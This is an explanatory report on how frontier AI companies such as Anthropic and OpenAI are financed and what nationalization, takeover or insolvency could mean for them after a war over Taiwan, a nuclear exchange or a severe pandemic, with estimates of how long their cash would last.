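# Nationalization or corporate survival: what would happen to frontier AI companies after a catastrophe

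## What does nationalization mean here, and what kind of catastrophe is in question?

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, the rocket maker that owns xAI. Training and running the models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips. To differing degrees, the companies rely on cloud providers to supply those chips and on investors, lenders and customers to pay for them. A nuclear war, a war between great powers or a severe pandemic could cause all four groups to withdraw at about the same time.

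Suppose a war over Taiwan shuts the stock exchanges and makes lenders afraid to lend. An AI company owes its cloud providers a payment at the end of the month, but it can't sell shares or borrow. Its business customers are in trouble too, and many have cut back. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has begun asking how soon it can have more of the models' capacity. Somebody then has to decide who gets the models, the chips and the staff.

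Anthropic's contracts are roughly like this. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company had committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud computing and owed much of it regardless of use, while many customers could cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic would probably not run short of money in the first month, though. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported about $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow for the first half of 2026. The company's stock-market listing in November then raised another $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). No company could raise money this way while the exchange was shut.

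Nationalizing an AI company could leave its models, chips and staff under different control. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run it. The company usually holds the weights, but most of the chips belong to others. Anthropic's models, for example, run in data centers owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other cloud providers. A government that seized Anthropic's shares would get the weights and the company's financial obligations, but it would still have to negotiate with providers such as Amazon for chips, and the staff could quit.

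### From reporting duties to a state project

People use the word "nationalization" for different things. In *Bank Nationalization* (2009), written while Washington was arguing over whether to take over Citigroup, Elliott defined it as moving the ownership or control of a bank from its shareholders to the government. In *A History of Nationalization in the United States*, Hanna also counts a change in either ownership or control, and concedes that this blurs the line between a takeover and other kinds of intervention. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the word more broadly in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. It calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization, and equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalization.

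A narrower usage works better for AI companies, because the wide one throws together cases that leave shareholders, creditors and staff in very different positions. In the narrower sense, nationalization means that a government takes ownership of a company, or of enough of it to run it. Soft nationalization means that a government gains more and more control through orders, contracts, access rules or minority stakes, without owning the company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats all of this as one continuum, with formal seizure at its outer edge. From light to heavy, the steps run roughly like this:

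1. Reporting duties. The company makes its own decisions but has to tell the government about them, for instance about its safety tests or its largest computing clusters.
2. Priority orders. Under the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, the government can place an order that a company must fill before its other business. The government is still a paying customer, but it goes to the front of the line.
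3. Minority stakes. The government holds some of the shares, as it already does at the chip maker Intel. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% stake in each leading AI company for American sovereign funds.
4. Government-run operation of a private firm. Officials, or managers whom they choose, run the business. The shareholders keep their title to it.
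5. Full ownership. The government acquires the company and owes its former owners just compensation, the payment that the Constitution requires when the state takes private property. That normally means market value at the time, which after a crash could be a small fraction of what the company was worth a month earlier. Elliott made the same point about the weakest banks of 2009, whose shareholders would have cost little to pay off.
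6. A state AGI project. The government sets up its own program to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and the program replaces the companies. It could hire their researchers and take over their computing capacity without ever buying their shares.

This ranking is only rough, since a priority order for half of a company's computing capacity would change its day-to-day operations far more than a 5% stake would.

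American railroads in the First World War are the clearest case of control without ownership. In December 1917 President Woodrow Wilson took control of all of them except local city lines. According to Hanna, the government ran the network as a single system, repaired tracks and stations, ordered thousands of cars and engines, and raised wages, while the companies still owned the underlying assets. In return, the companies received their average net operating income for the three years to June 1917, which most of them thought fair or even generous. Congress returned the railroads fully to private control in 1920. Both Elliott's definition and Hanna's would make this a nationalization. In the narrower sense, it belongs at the fourth step, and the difference matters because the shareholders still owned their companies when government control ended.

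A small stake in an AI company could do the reverse and bring ownership with hardly any control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share held by the founders' own company carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. A separate trust generally elects the majority of the board. A government with 5% of the ordinary shares would profit if the stock rose, but it would be outvoted whenever the founders disagreed with it.

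Knowing who owns an AI company tells us fairly little about who makes its decisions. The Cairo Review describes the real contest as one over authority, above all the authority to decide when a model is safe enough to release. It observes that Beijing can make a private lab serve as a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door."

Elliott also considers how long a takeover lasts, which discussions of AI tend to skip. The government sold the failed bank IndyMac within a few months of seizing it in 2008. It also hoped to exit Continental Illinois quickly after taking that bank over in 1984, but doing so took seven years. About seven years separate GPT-2, an OpenAI model that had trouble staying on one subject for a page, from the AI systems of late 2026. A "temporary" takeover of an AI company that lasted that long could cover the whole period in which the important decisions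 get made.

### Three levels of catastrophe

What a government could do with any of these tools depends on how much of the country still works, so it makes sense to sort catastrophes by how much they leave working rather than by their cause.

A financial shock is a catastrophe in which markets fail but cities are undamaged, such as a severe pandemic or a war over Taiwan that never reaches the American mainland. The courts and the power grid still operate, and contracts can still be enforced. Data centers and their chips keep working, though a Taiwan war would also cut off the supply of new chips, since the island's factories make most of the world's advanced ones. At this level, the AI company's trouble is mainly money, and the government can still choose whether to help, wait or take over.

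Partial destruction means that the country loses some of its cities and infrastructure. The scenario here is a limited nuclear exchange in which perhaps a handful of warheads hit bases, ports and a few cities. The country loses some data centers, power lines and fiber-optic cables, along with people who knew how to run them. The federal government still functions but is likely to be rationing electricity, fuel and transport, so even a company with plenty of cash might not be allowed the power to run its chips. Its fate would depend less on what it can pay than on whether officials think AI should get electricity ahead of hospitals and water plants.

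General collapse is the level at which the national economy stops working. In a large nuclear war, smoke from burning cities could dim the sunlight enough to ruin harvests across much of the world. Money would buy little, and courts would have more urgent work than bankruptcies. Copies of the weights might well survive, since they fit on a small stack of drives, but running them would take a working data center, steady power, spare parts and technicians with enough to eat. "Nationalization" may not mean anything under these conditions. Whoever controlled the surviving machines, whether a general, a state governor or a utility, would control any AI that still ran.

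These levels can blend into one another. A war over Taiwan could start at the first level and end at the third, and a pandemic with a high enough death rate could make the economy collapse without any physical destruction.

The Cairo Review lists a major military crisis and a catastrophic cyber or biological incident among the few conditions that might lead a government to seize AI companies outright, and it predicts that Beijing would consider harder measures in a wartime crisis around Taiwan. The same events would also wipe out the companies' orders, so they would be least able to refuse a takeover just when the government wanted one. A small precedent comes from the First World War. Hanna writes that a Pennsylvania fuse maker, Federal Enameling and Stamping, told the government it was about to close for lack of money, and the government took it over and had a federally owned corporation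 run it.

### Which companies, and what could become of them

Some companies would be more exposed than others. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, so a collapse in demand for it would hit nearly their whole business. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which earns large profits from advertising. SpaceX is harder to place. It has rocket and satellite businesses to fall back on, but it also sought $75 billion from the stock market in June 2026, according to CBS News, which suggests it has little cash to spare.

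Data center owners include hyperscalers and neoclouds. The hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller firms that rent out AI chips. They often borrow heavily, and a missed payment from one big tenant could put them out of business.

The categories overlap. Google trains its own frontier models, rents computing to Anthropic and competes with it for customers. According to Kahn, SpaceX's AI business is also one of Anthropic's four largest computing suppliers. If Anthropic couldn't pay, two of its creditors would be direct rivals with an obvious use for its researchers.

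An AI company that loses its outside money could end up in one of four positions.

It might survive independently, by living on its savings, cutting back on training new models and persuading its suppliers to wait.

A richer firm might absorb the AI company, either by buying all of it or by hiring its staff and licensing its model weights while the rest goes through bankruptcy.

The company might stay in private hands but work under government orders, with the state deciding which jobs come first and paying for them. Where step four belongs is a matter of judgment. The railroads of 1917 go here because they had private owners throughout, though that classification is debatable.

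The last possibility is state ownership, or a state project that makes the company redundant. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes state ownership in fair detail. The proposal would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and the computing side would become a strictly regulated utility, like water or electricity, with local or regional owners. Pay would follow civil service scales, and employees who disliked that could leave for any private lab still offering more. The proposal is meant for a burst bubble, not a war. After a real catastrophe there might be no private lab offering more, which would make it much easier for the state to keep people at government wages.

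A state project might leave the old company worse off than a purchase would. If officials could get a copy of the weights, the computing capacity and the hundred or so researchers they most wanted, they would have little reason to take on the company's debts. Investors would then own a company that had lost those researchers but was still bound by its compute contracts.

Who controls advanced AI, and under what rules, depends on which of the four outcomes occurs, because many of the present rules apply only to particular companies. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and the trust that elects most of its directors exists to help hold it to that commitment. A government ministry, or a rival that bought only the weights and hired the staff, would not have to keep the charter or the trust.

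A company's promises about how its models will be used are just as vulnerable. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It could refuse partly because it had other customers. If a war left the Pentagon as its only paying customer, the same refusal might put the company out of business.

None of this makes private control the safe choice. Schneier and Sanders argue that public ownership would make the models more open and more responsive to voters, while R Street sees danger in any government control. The Cairo Review is concerned more with how nationalization happens than whether it does. It warns that Washington could leave the labs largely to themselves until a crisis forces a "rushed, legally improvised, and politically contested intervention", and that officials would then have to settle, during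 a war, who may overrule an AI company.

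## How do frontier AI companies pay for what they do?

Frontier AI companies raise money from investors and lenders, earn more from customers, and spend a large part of both on computing. Several of the firms that sell them the computing also own shares in them, lend to them and buy their products. The money moves roughly like this:

1. Investors buy shares in an AI company. Banks and bond funds lend to hyperscalers and neoclouds, which use the loans to build data centers and fill them with chips.
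2. The AI company signs contracts to rent that computing, often years ahead, and pays as the owners deliver it.
3. Customers pay the AI company. Individuals mostly take out subscriptions, while most businesses pay for what they use. Some businesses buy the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, so a firm that rents chips to Anthropic may also collect Anthropic's revenue for it.
4. Cloud companies and chip makers put some of their earnings back into the AI company, by buying its shares or helping to finance its next data center.

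Anthropic is the easiest company to follow through these steps because it had to publish its finances before it could sell shares to the public in November 2026. In the first half of the year it spent $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that the buildings and chips are on other companies' balance sheets, and that those companies can borrow to build because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

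Amazon, Google and Microsoft each supply computing to Anthropic, own a large stake in it, compete with it and use its models, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic warned investors that the three could put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's.

### What Anthropic earns and spends

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. By Kahn's count, about 80% of that ($13.1 billion) came from businesses that pay according to use. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million in the year to the end of September. Most of this income could shrink quickly. In June, Anthropic's customers had signed up for only about $10.8 billion of future business, less than the company took in during the quarter that had just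 ended.

Computing cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion. Less than half of that went on serving customers, which Kahn said cost $2.4 billion for the whole half-year. The rest goes largely on research and training new models. Anthropic could train less in a bad year, but that wouldn't save much if it had already committed to paying for the chips.

The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, about five times its revenue. Almost none of this was money spent. The operating loss, the amount by which the cost of running the business exceeded revenue, was only $693 million. Mowshowitz attributes the rest to convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion this way, and the shares it could take are later worth $5 billion. The accounts then show a $4 billion expense,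 although Anthropic hasn't paid anyone. The reported loss therefore grows as the company's shares gain value. In the third quarter, revaluing notes and similar instruments likewise accounted for $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It blamed $5.0 billion of computing rented on short contracts, at much higher prices than its long ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding the donations and stock-based pay, its margin was 15%, down from 19% a quarter earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The short contracts raised Anthropic's costs, but they would also be the easiest expense to cut if demand fell.

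Anthropic is not short of cash for now. By Mowshowitz's figures, it had used up only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Nolan put its available money on September 30 at $146.6 billion, including a credit line.

The stock-market listing then nearly doubled the September figure. Anthropic's closing announcement put its own share of the public offering at $91.6 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News had reported $81.3 billion on the first day of trading, which excluded the extra shares that the underwriters had an option to buy. Seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price. Together with the September figure, these sales bring the total to about $264 billion, minus fees and whatever Anthropic has spent since.

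### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Reports of Anthropic's compute commitments range from $276 billion to $901 billion. According to Rijo, the October version of the prospectus left the overall total blank, which is probably why reporters who added up the parts got different sums.

The smallest figure, $276 billion, covers only Anthropic's minimum payments to the three big clouds. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, listed $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as the clouds deliver it. Payments to SpaceX could add as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, bringing the total to about $397 billion. A week earlier, Kahn reported $389.9 billion for the same four suppliers. The totals differ because the Google commitment grew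 by $6.8 billion during that week.

The largest figure, $900.9 billion, comes from an amendment that Anthropic filed on November 10. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) describes the total as covering purchases and leases, mostly for computing.

| Total | What it counts | When stated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | November 2 | Sean |
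| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from all major providers | October 26 | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | Computing deals that start in 2026 or 2027, plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | October 26 | Forlini |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing plus chip leases | October 26 | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 | November 2 | Rijo |
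| $900.9 billion | The same, updated | November 10 | EconoTimes |

Anthropic's commitments could exceed $900.9 billion because some contracts have no fixed price. Anthropic estimates that these could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But about $213.8 billion of the early-November total belonged to deals that carried termination rights or still had conditions to meet before they could begin, so Anthropic might get out of some of them.

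The $900 billion is due over many years, so the payment dates matter more than the total. About $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic expects the cumulative bill to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves roughly $381 billion for the 39 months after the first year, or about $117 billion a year. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. That nearly covers the first year's computing, before staff and other costs, but is far short of $117 billion. The company can fill the gap with its cash for a while, but over several years it needs much more revenue. It told investors in the prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

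Fixed costs are hard to cover when income falls, as airlines with leased planes find in a recession. Anthropic has been trying to reduce this risk by offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, as Kahn reported, but $10.8 billion of signed business is still small compared with what the company owes.

### Suppliers that are also investors

People in finance call this arrangement circular because a supplier gives money to a customer, who uses it to buy from the supplier. Google, for example, sells Anthropic computing, owns part of the company, bought more shares in November, and is set to provide up to $20 billion of financing for data centers that Anthropic plans to lease for its own use. Forlini puts the corresponding figures at $42 billion for Broadcom and $15 billion for Amazon.

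Anthropic also finances chips indirectly, by renting Google's chips from a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for one deal. The vehicle borrows money to buy the chips and repays its lenders with Anthropic's rent. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts the vehicle's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The lenders therefore rely much more on Broadcom, a large and profitable chip company, than on Anthropic. Forkast puts the total debt of this kind at $71 billion. The two figures would agree if the larger one includes a further $36 billion deal that Forkast calls preliminary.

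Besides $8.0 billion of convertible notes, Amazon has offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon supplies the promised computing. The facility expires thirty months after the stock-market listing, around May 2029, in the middle of the years when Anthropic's bills are due to rise.

OpenAI has similar arrangements. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes says Nvidia is backing large debts for OpenAI's data centers, while OpenAI agrees to buy Nvidia's chips. Rolfes thinks it is "just crazy" to use the chips as collateral for loans because they lose value quickly, but concedes that the chips earn money while they do.

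The AI companies' revenue is more than their suppliers' money coming back. Anthropic took in about $33.2 billion from customers in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $26.0 billion the seven suppliers paid for their shares in November. That $26.0 billion would cover less than five months of the coming year's computing bill. But circular financing concentrates the risk. If Anthropic got into trouble, Google would lose a tenant and see its shares fall in the same week, and Broadcom might have to pay the chip vehicle's lenders.

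### OpenAI, SpaceX and Google

OpenAI is losing far more money than Anthropic. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported on December 1 that the company would spend $45 billion more than it took in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The 2026 figure is about 80% above the company's February forecast. According to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Is Burning $45 Billion This Year, 80% More Than It Planned*, the company burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so most of the overrun came later. Ehsan blames the overrun on infrastructure, a custom chip, a planned consumer device and tougher competition.

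In the third quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion. That loss was larger than Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding, according to a Financial Times comparison cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

OpenAI's plan for 2027 also depends on revenue tripling, from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue stayed flat and costs rose as planned, the company would burn about $110 billion instead of $40 billion. It has a little over $100 billion in cash. The actual burn would be smaller because some costs would fall with lower use, but OpenAI is much less able than Anthropic to withstand a year of disappointing revenue.

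OpenAI's commitments are about as large. Ehsan puts them at roughly $750 billion of computing through 2030. Anthropic's total is larger, but it runs to 2045, and only about $452 billion of it falls before 2031. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, found that OpenAI's own compute target had risen by $256 billion between February and July, while its projected cash burn through 2030 had fallen to $278 billion. To plan for both, OpenAI must have expected much higher revenue or large savings elsewhere. Its actual cash burn for 2026 then exceeded the forecast by a wide margin.

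In September OpenAI tried to raise $30 billion from investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later lowered its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. On November 6 Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported that OpenAI had raised $11 billion. Ehsan reported the same figure nearly four weeks later. OpenAI has given investors more time and postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027.

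Part of the problem is trust. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that OpenAI told investors in September its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than the figure it had given a month before. Annualized revenue is usually calculated by scaling a short period's sales up to a full year, so it's easy to inflate. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

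SpaceX, xAI's parent, raised $85.7 billion in its June listing, including the underwriters' extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That gives it more of a cushion than its need for outside money might suggest. It also rents out computing, and its contracts with Anthropic are worth up to $120.5 billion, more than the listing raised. SpaceX, like Google, therefore stands to lose a lot if a rival can't pay.

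Google is the least dependent on AI investors because it can draw on Alphabet's advertising profits. It also designs its own AI chips and owns data centers, so it avoids much of the rent that Anthropic and OpenAI pay for computing. But a good part of its cloud business depends on a single customer, Anthropic, which is due to pay it at least $121.3 billion.

### The firms that own the data centers

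Hyperscalers pay for much of their construction out of their existing businesses. Microsoft had an operating cash flow of $58 billion in the quarter to September 2026 and plans to spend about $170 billion on capital investment in the calendar year, as Ehsan reported. At that rate, it would have about $60 billion a year left after this investment, before dividends and share buybacks. Losing a large AI customer would hurt Microsoft, but it could probably keep paying its bills.

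Microsoft's order book is harder to judge. Its customers have signed contracts for $677 billion of future business, but Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of that comes from OpenAI, its best-known AI tenant, so investors can't tell from its accounts how much future revenue depends on one money-losing company. Anthropic's $44.9 billion minimum would be about 7% of the total if all of it counts. If OpenAI cut its spending, Microsoft would have to find other tenants for capacity it had already paid to build.

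Neoclouds have no business like Office or Azure to pay for their chips, so a typical neocloud signs a long contract with an AI company and borrows against it to buy them. CoreWeave has a multi-year deal with Anthropic that Cape Fear Advisors values at $6.8 billion. TeraWulf, which started as a bitcoin miner, signed a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky. In each case the lender is relying on the tenant to pay. If the tenant stops paying, the neocloud still owes interest and has to rent out the chips again, when other landlords may be trying to do the same.

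Some of the power agreements behind Anthropic's data centers last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub, so somebody has to keep paying for the power after the first generation of chips is obsolete.

### The credit pullback of autumn 2026

Borrowing became more expensive in the autumn. Other borrowers have to compete with the US government for lenders' money (Zitron, 2026, *Credit Crunch*). In early October, a lender could get 5.33% a year from a ten-year Treasury note, so it wanted a good deal more from a data center company that might fail. On $100 billion of borrowing, each extra percentage point costs $1 billion a year.

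Lenders were also growing nervous about AI in particular. Zitron reported that $18 billion of debt for data centers linked to Oracle, the software company, was trading at 84 cents on the dollar. A price that low also makes new borrowing more expensive. An investor who pays $84 for a ten-year bond with a face value of $100 and annual interest of $7 earns about 9.5% a year if the borrower repays in full, and so has little reason to accept 7% on a new bond with the same risk. This is a serious problem for neoclouds such as CoreWeave, which need to borrow repeatedly to keep building.

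AI stocks also fell. Anthropic's valuation slipped from $1.5 trillion at its listing to $1.4 trillion by early December, and Microsoft's shares lost almost 9% in a month. Landymore attributes the wider fall to worries about spending and the prospect of stricter regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. One investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble." Around the same time, The Information reported that unsold servers and falling rental prices were raising doubts about demand for Nvidia's chips. Lower rental prices would reduce neoclouds' income and make their chips worth less as collateral.

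Anthropic still carried out the largest stock-market listing ever during this pullback, and priced it above the range it had proposed. Investors seem to have become choosier, and OpenAI and the more indebted data center companies have been hurt the most.

### A bubble, or a business growing into its bills?

Zitron thinks the whole structure will fail. He says the AI companies and the firms that build for them need at least $50 billion of new debt every year, probably with junk ratings, which indicate a substantial risk of default. Lenders who are already selling Oracle-linked debt at a loss are unlikely to provide that much. Without it, he argues, the data centers won't get built, and the AI companies can't grow enough to meet their commitments.

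This argument fits OpenAI and the neoclouds better than Anthropic. Anthropic has about $264 billion available, so it doesn't have to borrow next year, whatever lenders think of it. Mowshowitz reads the same prospectus as showing a profitable company that has spent very little of the money it raised.

They disagree mainly about growth. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. Two more quarters of growth at that rate would bring its annualized revenue to nearly $150 billion, well above the average yearly computing bill through 2030. But growth had been 144% the quarter before, and price cuts and discounts reduced the latest increase by about $600 million. If growth slows as sharply again, Anthropic could spend years covering part of its costs from savings. A few more quarters of results should show which of them is closer to right.

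Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company can't wait for that evidence, because it has to order computing capacity years before it knows how much it will earn from it. It may lose customers if it orders too little and be unable to pay if it orders too much. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand disappoints. That's sensible protection against a year of weak sales, but it presumably wouldn't protect the company if a war closed the stock exchange.

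## What would a war or a severe pandemic do to that money?

New funding for AI companies would probably stop within days of a catastrophe. The money they had already raised would last from a few months for an indebted neocloud to several years for Anthropic, as long as banks and payment systems kept working.

### Exchanges close and new issues stop

The New York Stock Exchange closed on July 31, 1914, as war broke out in Europe, and didn't reopen for share trading until mid-December. The United States wasn't in the war, but European investors wanted to sell their American shares and take the proceeds home in gold, and the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, wanted the gold to stay. The historian William Silber says in an interview with NYU Stern that McAdoo made the decision to close the exchange, although the public was told that the exchange's governors had made it. *The New York Stock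 Exchange in the Crisis of 1914*, the exchange president's account, lists only one earlier forced closure, which lasted ten days in 1873.

The closure meant that people who had counted on selling shares might run to their banks for cash instead. McAdoo issued emergency currency to keep the banks supplied, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Why Wall Street Closed Its Doors for Four Months* (2023). Bond trading resumed on November 28, about two weeks before share trading.

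Moscow's closure in 2022 was shorter but harsher. The exchange suspended share trading on February 28, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, and reopened on March 24 for just 33 stocks, which foreigners still couldn't sell. Russian shares traded in London for a few days longer, and those of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, lost nearly all their value there. Investors who remember this have good reason to sell at the first sign of a war, which makes a closure more likely.

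If the stock exchange closed, Anthropic would keep its cash, but its employees couldn't sell their shares and would probably want more of their pay in cash. OpenAI would have a bigger problem if its funding round was still open, because investors who couldn't sell their other assets would struggle to find the money.

### Lenders refuse to refinance

In March 2020 credit became scarce within weeks, and the Federal Reserve restored it almost as fast. As Covid-19 spread, American shares lost about a third of their value in under five weeks. Investors sold whatever they could for cash, including Treasury bonds, which they normally buy when they are frightened. For most of March, hardly any junk-rated companies managed to sell bonds.

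The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate to nearly zero on March 15 and bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in about four weeks. On March 23 it announced that it would buy corporate bonds too, and lending revived before it had bought any. Carnival, whose cruise ships were idle, borrowed $4 billion at the start of April, though it had to pay 11.5% a year.

The Fed's 2020 corporate bond programs were mainly for companies that had an investment-grade rating when the crisis began. OpenAI, which has no rating, wouldn't have qualified, and neither would a neocloud with junk-rated debt. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have qualified easily. A similar rescue would therefore reach AI companies mostly through the cloud providers that rent them computing power, which could decide how long to wait for payment.

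### Customers, insurers and suppliers pull back

Start-ups that depend on venture capital would probably be among the first customers to cut their use of AI. But a company that had just laid off half its accountants might use AI more, so AI revenue wouldn't necessarily fall at the same rate as the economy.

Insurance would help little. Property policies commonly exclude war, and after the SARS outbreak of 2003 many insurers also excluded losses from viruses. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required standalone cyber policies to exclude major state-backed attacks. Lenders often require borrowers to keep their buildings insured, so if insurers withdrew from a region, a neocloud there could break the terms of its loan before it suffered any damage.

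A Taiwan war would stop most deliveries of new AI chips. This would reduce some of the AI companies' bills, since Anthropic pays its clouds only for what they deliver. Chips already in place would become scarcer, so a neocloud's collateral might gain value if customers could still pay to use it. But a chip shortage could cut off Amazon's credit line to Anthropic, which depends on the same deliveries. Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5 billion more in Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and could choose not to use it.

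A pandemic would cause a shortage of healthy workers. In the spring of 2020, New York's grid operator had control-room staff live on site to keep them from catching Covid-19. With a deadlier disease, data center operators might have to house their technicians on site or shut down some machines.

Governments also need to borrow in a war, and they can give their own borrowing priority. In 1918 the United States set up a Capital Issues Committee to review large private share and bond issues and discourage those that didn't help the war effort. Under a modern version, an AI company might still be able to raise money if the Pentagon wanted its models, while a neocloud building for an entertainment company might struggle to.

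### The Gulf strikes of March 2026

War has already damaged data centers. On March 1, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it as well. Amazon said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that the strikes had caused structural damage and disrupted power. The company expected a long recovery (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reported that month that the outages had spread to banking and payments.

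AI companies kept raising money at a record pace. OpenAI completed a $122 billion round in March, according to Your AI Reference (2026), though its investors had probably agreed to much of it before the strikes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on June 1 that institutional investors had put more than $90 billion into Anthropic since the start of the year. About $65 billion of that came in late May, nearly three months after the strikes. SpaceX and Anthropic then went public in record stock-market listings.

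Investors didn't abandon AI after damage to a few buildings thousands of miles from San Francisco. This is only weak evidence of how they would react to a war over Taiwan, which would involve China and cut off the supply of chips.

### What a Taiwan war would cost

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics updated its estimate of the cost of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If the United States were drawn in, the world would lose $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of its output, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. Taiwan would lose 40% of its output, South Korea 23%, China 11% and the United States 6.6%. This is the worst of five scenarios; the others are a blockade, heightened tensions, the status quo and reconciliation.

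The total has barely changed since early 2024, when Bloomberg estimated it at around $10 trillion. According to Taiwan News, the earlier model included lost chip supplies, disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and financial market effects. It assumed a regional war, so it doesn't cover nuclear strikes on American cities, which would be much worse.

American output fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007–09, so a loss of 6.6% would be severe. Share prices could fall much further than output. In that recession, American shares lost more than half their value. AI companies might do worse than the average business, because they depend heavily on Taiwanese chips and on investors who expect fast growth.

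### How many months would the money last?

A simple formula gives a rough answer:

months of survival = usable cash ÷ (fixed computing payments + payroll + other costs − remaining revenue)

The table applies it to three companies, assuming that none of them can raise new money. The cash-rich company resembles Anthropic in late 2026, and the cash-burning one resembles OpenAI. The neocloud is hypothetical. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and costs and revenue are monthly.

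| | Cash-rich AI company | Cash-burning AI company | Neocloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable cash | 240 | 100 | 3 |
| Fixed computing payments (for the neocloud: loans, power and rent) | 5.9 | 5.5 | 0.80 |
| Payroll | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Other costs | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.10 |
| Revenue before the catastrophe | 5.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| **Months if revenue falls 30%** | 70 | 18 | 12 |
| **Months if revenue falls 80%** | 38 | 14 | 4 |

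If the cash-rich company's revenue fell by 80%, for example, it would take in about $1.1 billion a month and spend $7.4 billion. It would lose nearly $6.3 billion a month, so $240 billion would last about 38 months.

The $240 billion consists of $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*) and $117.6 billion from November's share sales. It excludes credit lines, which might not be available. The computing payments are the $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026, spread evenly. Payroll and other costs are guesses based on Anthropic's non-computing spending in the second quarter.

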